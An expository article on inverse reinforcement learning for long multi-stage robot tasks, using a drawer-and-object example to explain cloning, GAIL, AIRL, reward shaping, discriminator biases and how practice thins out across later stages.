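# Reward learning from expert demonstrations in long, multi-stage tasks

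## Inverse reinforcement learning and tasks made of stages

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an expert's demonstrations of a task, a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. The term also refers to methods that attempt this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives each step a numerical score, and an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In IRL, the designer supplies examples of good behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from them, and the agent trains on that function.

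*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for it. Research on tasks with sub-tasks developed separately. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), which applied IRL to tasks with delayed rewards, credits Dietterich with treating a sub-task as its own decision problem, and McGovern and Barto with forming subgoals from states that successful policies often visit.

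A learned reward is most appealing when nobody can write a good one by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned IRL into a way of training agents for such cases. Their motivating example was driving, where it is hard to state exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another. In robotic suturing, an example from Krishnan and colleagues, the outcome that matters is the volume of the scar, which doesn't help a robot decide where to put the next stitch. Handwritten rewards also have loopholes. If a robot is rewarded for every moment that a drawer is open, it gets the most reward by opening the drawer and leaving it open.

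In a long task made of stages, a learned reward may credit the agent for the wrong stage, and the agent may rarely reach the stages it most needs to practise. These two problems tend to occur together.

### A robot and a drawer

In one example of a multi-stage task, a robot arm must open a drawer, put in a small object from the table beside it, and close the drawer again.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the joints, how far the drawer is open and where the object is. An *action* is one motor command. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training changes the policy. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. If the robot acts ten times a second and has twenty seconds, each episode lasts 200 steps, and this number of steps is the *horizon*, $T$. A *trajectory* is the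 sequence of states and actions in an episode.

If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the *return* of the episode is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that a reward is multiplied by once for each step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on the last step adds only about 0.135 to the return from the start. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of reinforcement learning in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as finding the policy with the highest expected return. A *sparse* reward is given only at completion or at a few events, for instance 1 when the object lies in the closed drawer. A *dense* reward is given at most steps, for instance whenever the gripper gets nearer the handle.

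### Copying the expert directly

Behavioural cloning (BC), the simplest way to use demonstrations, involves no reward. It uses supervised learning on the demonstrated states and actions to train a policy that outputs the expert's action in each state, so the robot does not need to move during training.

Suppose a robot trained to imitate an expert moves its gripper a centimetre too far to the left of a handle. The expert never missed, so no demonstration contains that state, and the policy has to extrapolate its next action. The gripper pulls, slips, and ends up in a state even less like those in the demonstrations. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets in use is usually called covariate shift, and in the worst case the resulting loss grows with the square of the horizon. One remedy, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, is to let the robot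 make mistakes and have the expert label each state it visits with the right action. This works well, but the expert has to remain available.

The effect of the drift depends on noise and the amount of data. Krishnan and colleagues simulated a car that had to park between two others, and gave the learner five demonstrations. With no noise in the car's motion, a policy copied straight from the demonstrations worked perfectly. With even a little noise, its accuracy dropped, and it needed 40 demonstrations to match a policy trained on a learned reward for 250 episodes.

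### The IRL loop

IRL puts a reward between the demonstrations and the policy. Most of its algorithms share one loop, which for the drawer goes like this:

1. Guess a reward. A common form is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, where the features $f$ might record the distance from gripper to handle, whether the drawer is open and whether the object is inside. The first weights $\theta$ can be arbitrary.
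2. Train a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, until the robot collects about as much of it as it can.
3. Run the trained policy and compare its trajectories with the expert's. Perhaps the expert's drawer is open for 120 of the 200 steps on average, and the robot's for 30.
4. Revise the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher relative to the robot's. Here that means raising the weight on an open drawer. Return to step 2.

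The loop can stop when no reward of the permitted form separates the two behaviours by much. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a game,

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $f$ now stands for a candidate reward function, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ expects to collect under it. One player picks the reward that most favours the expert over the learner. The other picks the policy that shrinks the gap.

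A learner can do well at this game without ever finding the true reward. Suppose the true reward really is a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and write $\mu(\pi)$ for the (discounted) feature totals that a policy expects to accumulate. Then

$$|\theta^\top \mu(\pi) - \theta^\top \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|\theta\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \varepsilon$$

whenever the learner's totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. So Abbeel and Ng could promise performance close to the expert's while conceding that they might never recover the expert's reward, since many rewards fit the same demonstrations. The promise depends on the right features being in the list. If no feature records whether the object is inside, no choice of weights can tell a full drawer from an empty one.

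IRL has two advantages over cloning for these tasks. The robot experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training, so it can learn to recover from a missed handle. A reward can also remain correct when the scene changes. For example, a reward for an open drawer still applies if the cabinet moves ten centimetres, whereas the copied motor commands would be wrong. Ng and Russell, quoted by Swamy and colleagues, described the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

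The drawback is step 2, which requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, with all its searching, on every pass through the loop. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is odd, because imitating an expert ought to be easier than discovering good behaviour from scratch, yet the standard method repeatedly solves the harder problem.

### Maximum entropy, visit matching and GAIL

Three versions of the loop come up constantly. They differ mainly in what they compare at step 3.

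Matching feature totals leaves many possible behaviours to choose from. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by taking, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's totals, the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. If actions have predictable effects, that distribution is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

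where $\zeta$ is a trajectory, $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along it, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. An expert who fumbles now and then is merely improbable under this model, where a stricter method might find no sensible reward that fits.

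Learning means choosing $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\tilde f - \sum_s D_s f_s ,$$

the expert's average feature totals minus the learner's expected ones, with $D_s$ the expected number of visits to state $s$. For the drawer, a feature equal to 1 whenever the drawer is open has gradient $120 - 30 = 90$, so its weight goes up. Ziebart and colleagues computed the visits from a complete map of which action leads where. They had one, because their experts were 25 taxi drivers and their states were the road segments around Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. For a robot arm there is usually no such map, and the learner has to estimate visits by running the policy.

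One can also do without features and compare visits directly. The *occupancy measure* of a policy,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

records how often the policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. The expected return under any reward $r$ is just $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward at once. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that if IRL may choose any reward function at all, with no penalty on the choice, then training on its output gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

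That is a bad target when demonstrations are few. Almost every possible state-action pair is missing from the data, and a policy that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore wanted a softer measure of mismatch, and got one from a classifier. In their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a neural network called the discriminator, $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a pair came from the agent and not from the expert. The objective is

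$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_\pi(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Training alternates between two updates. The discriminator takes a small step towards telling the two sources apart, and then the policy takes a small step with $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward, so that pairs resembling the expert's pay more. With the best possible discriminator, the sum over state-action pairs equals (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, restates this equivalence for an unrestricted class of cost functions, a condition that no real network quite meets.

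GAIL's reward changes as the policy changes, and once the agent and expert are indistinguishable, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and the reward is flat. Osa and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, do not fully class GAIL as IRL because it does not recover the reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) similarly acknowledges that the rewards may not correspond to any true reward, though they can be used to match the expert's visitation distribution. In long tasks, this distinction matters less than it might seem, because the agent trains on the discriminator's score whether or not it is a true reward, and a score that rewards the wrong stage does the same damage in both cases.

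### What makes a task multi-stage

A *stage* is a stretch of a task that must be completed before the next can succeed, and a *subgoal* is the state, or set of states, that marks its end. The drawer task has three subgoals: drawer open, object inside, and drawer closed. A task can be long without having stages. A taxi trip has many steps, but a driver who misses one turn can usually take another, and no particular road has to come first. Krishnan and colleagues define a task as a sequence of subgoals, each a region of the state space, and count an episode as a success only if the agent reaches all of them in order.

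The order of the stages causes trouble. The drawer is closed both at the start and at the last subgoal, so its position alone doesn't show whether the robot has finished or has not begun. Errors also surface in later stages than the ones where they were made. In the parking task, a car that pulls up badly in the first manoeuvre may miss the space when it backs in during the second.

Much of the early evidence for IRL comes from tasks without this structure. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems, mostly balancing, swinging, reaching and running. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while BC never got past 60% of expert performance. On a simple reaching task, BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Unlike the drawer task, running repeats the same motion about every second, so an agent that has learned one stride has practised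 most of what it needs.

### Reward assignment, credit assignment and exploration

Discussions of long tasks often run three questions together, and a fix for one of them can leave the others untouched.

*Reward assignment* is how a learned reward is divided among the steps or stages of a task. In *reward misassignment*, this division leads the agent away from what the expert did. For example, suppose a robot is rewarded whenever a drawer is closed, whatever is in it. If the drawer starts closed, the robot can collect the reward by doing nothing. More practice will only reinforce this behavior, so the reward itself has to change.

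*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a reward, taking the reward itself as given. Suppose a robot correctly receives a reward of 1 when the object lies in the closed drawer, and it has just succeeded for the first time, after about 200 actions. Pulling the handle at step 40 was essential and twitching the wrist at step 90 was not, but the single reward doesn't show which action mattered. Gammelli and colleagues compare this to chess, where the result appears only at the end of the game. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there, and update each estimate using the estimate for the next state. The estimated value rises for holding the object over an open drawer before it rises for opening the drawer, and over many episodes the increase spreads back towards the start of the task.

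*Exploration* is trying actions with unknown results in order to find better behaviour. A robot that waves its arm at random may never open the drawer. In that case, even a perfect reward and perfect credit assignment for placing the object would not help, because no episode reaches that stage.

Starting the robot with the drawer already open helps to separate the three possible causes. If the robot now learns to put the object in, the obstacle was probably exploration. If it shuts the empty drawer and earns a high return for doing so, the reward is wrong. If it has succeeded many times under a sound reward and still does not repeat the success, the most likely cause is credit assignment.

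In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the agent explores. In IRL, step 4 revises it based on what the agent did. For example, if a GAIL robot has never opened the drawer, every open-drawer state in the discriminator's training data comes from the expert. The discriminator can then classify every state with an open drawer as expert-like without making an error on that data, which includes no clumsy placements to learn from. When the robot first opens the drawer, it may receive a high reward for standing still while the object is on the table, until the discriminator has trained on enough of those states to lower their reward.

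## What demonstrations leave undecided about which stage earns the reward

A demonstration of the drawer task records states and actions but not rewards, so the learning algorithm has to infer how much reward each stage should earn. Many ways of assigning reward to the stages fit the same demonstrations equally well.

The table gives three of them, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Each row lists the reward for completing each stage.

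| Reward | Open the drawer | Put the object in | Close the drawer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Deferred | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The expert earns 1 under every row, and a robot can do no better than copy the expert. But the rewards would affect an untrained robot differently. Moving its arm at random, it may occasionally pull the drawer open, but it will almost never get further. For opening the drawer, it receives 0 under the sparse reward, 1/3 under the equal split, and −1 under the deferred reward. Its early episodes would therefore teach it nothing under the sparse reward, to open drawers under the equal split, and to avoid the handle under the deferred reward.

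### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the rule that connects such rewards. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $N$ steps, every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once added and once subtracted, and these cancel. What remains is

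$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r'_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) \;-\; \Phi(s_0).$$

No action can change $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts in $s_0$. If $\Phi(s_N) = 0$, the returns of all policies from a given start state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

For the drawer, the sparse reward becomes the equal split if the potentials are 0 at the start, 1/3 with the drawer open, 2/3 with the object inside and 0 at the finish. The last stage, for instance, gives $1 + 0 - 2/3 = 1/3$. Potentials of 0, −1, −1 and 0 in the same four states produce the deferred reward.

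More demonstrations of the same kind don't help choose between the three rewards. In the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. Shaping multiplies the weight of every trajectory from the same start by $e^{-\Phi(s_0)}$, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. All three rewards therefore give the demonstrations the same likelihood.

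The subtraction in the formula keeps a robot from gaining reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing a stage. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and received no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Similarly, a drawer robot that earned 1/3 for every opening, with no penalty for shutting the drawer empty, could keep opening and shutting it for more reward. Under the equal split, shutting an empty drawer lowers the potential from 1/3 to 0, so the robot receives a penalty of 1/3.

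Some potentials teach much faster than others. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return obtainable from $s$, the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead, as Klassen points out. Ng and colleagues tried a rough version of this in a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals reached so far and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. For a fixed $t$, each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, which amounts to an equal split over the stages.

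### Episodes that end halfway

The condition $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ is easy to break in a staged task, because many episodes stop before the last stage. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, an agent gets $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99.

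The remedy is to count the potential as zero in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. If time runs out with the drawer open and empty, the equal split has to subtract the 1/3 it added, and the deferred reward has to add back the 1 it subtracted. Learning the potential from data does not make it zero at the end, so the programmer has to set it to zero there explicitly, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

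Suppose instead that an unfinished episode keeps its partial credit. One policy always gets the object into the drawer but never closes it, and another finishes the whole task half the time and achieves nothing otherwise. The sparse reward gives the first policy 0 and the second 1/2. The equal split with kept credit gives the first 2/3 and the second still 1/2, so the robot now earns more by never finishing. The deferred reward can instead discourage the robot from starting. A robot that finishes with probability $p$ once it has opened the drawer expects $-1 + 2p$, so it does better to leave the drawer closed if $p$ is below 1/2.

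Designers sometimes accept this risk. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials non-zero to speed up learning and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy. Progressive point matching, a reward for language models, also lets incomplete attempts keep partial credit.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to strip the shaping out of a learned reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds its score from two networks, $g$ for the reward and $h$ for the potential:

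$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

As in GAIL, a discriminator compares the agent with the expert. If $D$ is again the probability that a step came from the agent, AIRL fixes the form of its complement,

$$1 - D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

and trains the policy on $\log(1-D) - \log D$, which works out as $f - \log\pi(a \mid s)$.

The separation depends on $g$ taking only the current state as input. A shaping term also depends on the next state, so $g$ cannot represent it and $h$ must. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers the optimal value of each state, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the true reward depends on the state alone. It also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead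 to either of them in one step. For example, if a robot can either wait or complete its current stage, that stage is linked to the next.

Of the three drawer rewards, only the sparse one can be written as a reward for being in a state, in this case the finished state. AIRL would favour it because of the assumption that rewards have this form, even though the demonstrations do not rule out the other two.

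The assumption is useful where it holds. In small random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When $g$ also took actions as input, AIRL learned a shaped reward that worked in the original environment, but after the researchers changed the effects of the actions, a policy trained on that reward did little better than random. Likewise, if pulling opens the drawer in training, a reward for pulling works as well as a reward for the drawer being open, but it fails when the robot meets a cabinet that opens with a push.

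Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and retrained it on the learned reward. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward, while the policy GAIL had learned scored −58.8. But using only states can lower performance when nothing changes between training and use. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the version that also used actions scored 1,839.8.

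### The set of rewards that fit

Another way to handle the ambiguity is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and look for evidence that rules some out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies, and gives a framework for explaining why demonstrations from several tasks leave less ambiguity than demonstrations from one. For example, if the expert leaves the drawer shut when the object is missing, an open drawer probably has no value of its own. Even this evidence can't distinguish between the three rewards in the table if their potentials are handled correctly at the end of the task, because that kind of shaping preserves the best policy in every environment.

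Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with a *feasible reward set*: all the rewards, on a fixed scale, under which the demonstrated behaviour is good enough. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a stated limit $\epsilon^k$ on how far it may fall short of the best possible return. If $d^k$ lists how often that demonstrator visits each state-action pair, a reward $r$ stays in the set only if

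$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d^k \;\le\; \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $d$ ranges over the visit frequencies of all possible policies. Every new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay as it was.

None of the demonstrators needs to be close to optimal, as long as their combined constraints rule out the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut. They measured how far the behaviour that was best under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while that of a maximum entropy baseline dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools, with demonstrators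 who could each use one tool correctly. The learned score ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, compared with 50% for a constant score and an average of 32.3% for the maximum entropy baseline.

This is encouraging for staged tasks, where one person may be good at opening drawers and another at placing objects. But the method needs reasonable values for the limits $\epsilon^k$, which Kim and colleagues suggest tuning when they are unknown. The feasible set also contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. To avoid these, the method picks a reward under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by the widest margin. This favours rewards that separate good behaviour from bad, but the expert's behaviour can be optimal under every reward in the set without determining how the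 reward is split between stages.

### What a discriminator rewards at each stage

GAIL settles the split in a different way, through the visits of the agent. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)},$$

so the reward $-\log D$ equals $\log\big(1 + \rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi\big)$. It depends only on the ratio of expert visits to agent visits.

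In this example, the discriminator's only input is the robot's current stage. The expert spends 40% of its time opening, 35% placing and 25% closing. The next table shows the reward per step as the robot improves.

| Robot's time on opening / placing / closing | Opening | Placing | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% (early) | 0.37 | 1.59 | 3.26 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% (later) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
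| 40% / 35% / 25% (matched) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Early on, a step of closing earns almost nine times as much as a step of opening because the robot has done very little closing, not because closing is more important. As the robot's visits approach the expert's, the difference disappears, and at the end $D$ is ½ everywhere and every step earns $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training a separate discriminator for each stage, as some robot systems do, changes which visits enter the ratio.

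The final discriminator is therefore a poor reward to reuse, because a new robot trained on it from scratch would get 0.69 per step whatever it did. AIRL avoids this because its discriminator contains the policy's own probabilities. When $D$ reaches ½, $\exp f$ equals the expert's probability of taking that action, so $f$ still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

### Rewards that favour lingering

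A constant reward of 0.69 per step would be harmless if every episode had the same length, but if finishing the task ends the episode, it rewards the robot for not finishing. AIRL's guarantee does not rule out this problem, because a reward that is correct "up to a constant" may include that constant at every step.

Lingering can earn far more than finishing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that lingers forever at a reward of 0.6 per step collects $0.6/(1 - 0.99) = 60$, while a robot that finishes in ten steps at 1 per step collects about 9.6. Lingering would earn more at any reward above 0.1 per step. Even if the episode stopped after 200 steps, lingering at 0.6 per step would earn about 52.

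*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* traces a bias towards longer or shorter episodes to the sign of the reward. The usual GAIL reward, $-\log D$, is never negative, so it favours staying in the episode. The alternative, $\log(1-D)$, is never positive, so it favours ending the episode early, for instance by triggering a safety stop. AIRL's reward is the sum of the two and can take either sign. But an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative and it often learns to end episodes early.

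In the paper's example, a task has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while a second policy goes to the middle, returns to the start, and then heads for the goal. The best discriminator against that policy gives rewards (using natural logarithms) of 0.69 for the step from start to middle, 1.10 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the step back isn't penalized and lets the agent collect the first reward again.

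The same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, the researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output ½. The agent used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. Good results on tasks that reward survival are therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned what the expert wanted.

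The usual correction is to learn a reward for what comes after the end. Most implementations treat a finished episode as if it continued at zero reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* adds an explicit *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when an episode terminates and never leaves, and marks it with an extra input to the discriminator. Expert episodes contain this state too, so the discriminator can learn whether ending there resembles the expert. The return from the last real step becomes

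$$r(s_N, a_N) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the absorbing state also earns 0.6 a step, finishing in ten steps is worth about 9.6 + 54.3 = 63.9, slightly more than lingering. In practice, the value estimates learned this sum step by step, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

They tested the correction on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as fast as possible. With the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the learned absorbing reward, it learned the task quickly. But the correction only deals with how episodes end. It doesn't determine how much an intermediate stage should earn, so a robot can still linger at an open drawer if the discriminator scores that state too highly.

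### A shaping reward from the cloned policy

Since demonstrations can't identify the true reward, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, aim for a shaped version of it from the start. They wanted to explain why several earlier studies had found that starting adversarial imitation from a behaviourally cloned policy barely helps, even though it should save a lot of practice. In those studies, the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began.

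Their analysis splits the gap between expert and learner into parts. One part depends on how far the first policy is from the expert's, and cloning makes it small. Another is the *reward error*,

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\big[J(\pi_E, r^*) - J(\pi_1, r^*)\big] - \big[J(\pi_E, r_1) - J(\pi_1, r_1)\big]\Big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $r_1$ and $\pi_1$ are the reward and policy at the start of training, and $K$ is the number of training rounds. It measures how badly the first reward misjudges the expert's advantage over the first policy. Cloning the policy leaves $r_1$ random, so this error remains, and a good policy spends its first rounds training on a meaningless reward.

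Shaping offers a way round the problem. The reward error contains only differences between two policies' returns, and shaping leaves those differences unchanged, so any shaped version of $r^*$ will do. If the expert acts according to the maximum entropy model, then

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r^*(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the best achievable return from a state, counting a bonus for randomness. The right-hand side is the true reward shaped by the potential $V$, which is zero once the episode is over. So the logarithm of the expert's action probability is itself a shaped reward, and a cloned policy supplies an estimate of it. The algorithm, CoPT-AIL, clones the expert once, uses the result as the first policy and its logarithm as the first reward, and then continues with ordinary adversarial training.

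For $N$ demonstrations, horizon $T$, and $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the gap between expert and learner is at most of order

$$\frac{C|S||A|T^2}{KN} + \sqrt{\frac{|S||A|T^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{|S||A|T^4}{KN}},$$

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the reward error, and it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Xu and colleagues calculate that this improves on the bound for a standard method without pretraining once $N$ exceeds roughly $C\sqrt{|S||A|T^2/K}$.

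The factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the cloned policy visits a state and how often the expert does. Xu and colleagues argue that drift does little harm to the reward, because scoring a single action near the expert's path doesn't require running the cloned policy for a whole episode. But in a long task, a clone that misses the drawer handle may spend the rest of the episode in states the expert rarely enters, which would make $C$ very large and the guarantee weak.

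In experiments on eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier methods on every task. On four of them it came close to the expert with far less practice. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same speed as no pretraining, which is consistent with the analysis. The researchers measured the misjudgement directly, before division by $K$ and averaged over the steps of an episode. On Walker Stand, where a two-legged robot must stay upright, the cloned reward reduced the misjudgement from 56.76 to 1.51. The misjudgement shrank on five of the six tasks they checked, but on Cartpole Swingup it grew in size, from 2.69 to −10.77, even though CoPT-AIL learned that task quickly. All eight tasks involve standing, moving, balancing or spinning, and none has a stage that the agent must complete before it can practise the next. The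 experiments therefore don't test how accurate a cloned reward is in a stage that the clone rarely reaches.

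## Why some stages get far less practice than others

An agent can practise a stage only in episodes where it has already completed every earlier one. If $p_j$ is the probability that it completes stage $j$ once it gets there, then $N$ episodes give, on average,

$$N \, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{m-1}$$

attempts at stage $m$.

Suppose the drawer sticks and the task has four stages, with gripping the handle counted as a separate stage. The table shows the results that 1,000 episodes would give.

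| Stage | Success rate | Attempts | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the handle | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Pull the drawer open | 0.3 | 900 | 270 |
| Put the object in | 0.8 | 270 | 216 |
| Close the drawer | 0.8 | 216 | about 173 |

At these rates, the robot needs about 4,630 episodes to practise closing the drawer 1,000 times. Its time is spread even less evenly than its attempts. Suppose each stage takes 50 of the 200 steps when it goes well, and a robot that fails at a stage stays stuck there until the episode ends. The robot then spends 54% of its steps pulling at the drawer and 5.4% closing it, while an expert who never fails spends 25% on each stage.

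### Distance and bottlenecks

A stage can get little practice simply because it comes late in the task. If a task has ten stages, each with a success rate of 0.5, then 1,024 episodes give on average two attempts at the last stage and one completion, even though no single stage is especially hard.

A bottleneck is a stage that is hard wherever it falls in the task. Moving it changes which stages lose practice but not the number of completions. If the stage with the 0.3 success rate came last in the four-stage task, the robot would still finish about 173 times in 1,000, but the four stages would get 1,000, 900, 720 and 576 attempts.

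Raising the success rate of the sticking stage from 0.3 to 0.4 increases completions from 173 to 230, while raising that of the last stage from 0.8 to 0.9 increases them only to 194. In the ten-stage task, improving any one stage gives a smaller proportional gain than improving the sticking stage does. Raising one stage's success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 increases completions by a fifth, and doing so at all ten stages still gives only about six completions in 1,024 episodes.

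Dividing completions by attempts at each stage can help find a bottleneck. In *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained to pack a phone completed the second stage in 10 of 20 attempts before reinforcement learning, the third in 7 of 10, and the fourth in 6 of 7. But the robot reaches later stages less often, so their success rates are harder to estimate, and 6 of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a half to nearly 1.

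Cumulative success rates, which count the episodes that completed a stage and every stage before it, are harder to interpret. *GORDON* (2026), a paper on rewards for long manipulation tasks, reports that two earlier methods for learning rewards from video, XIRL and GraphIRL, could solve early stages such as opening a drawer, but their cumulative success rates dropped sharply in later stages. The paper attributes this to rewards that become uninformative as the task goes on. That may well be right, but the drop alone doesn't establish it, because cumulative rates fall from stage to stage even when the reward is equally good at every stage.

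### A tree with a million leaves

If every step counts as a stage, the same arithmetic makes the task nearly impossible to learn by trial and error. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes such a task as a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each step until it reaches a leaf. Only the leftmost leaf gives a reward, and the expert always goes left. With 20 steps there are $2^{20}$ leaves, or about a million, so an agent that chooses at random reaches the rewarded leaf about once in a million episodes.

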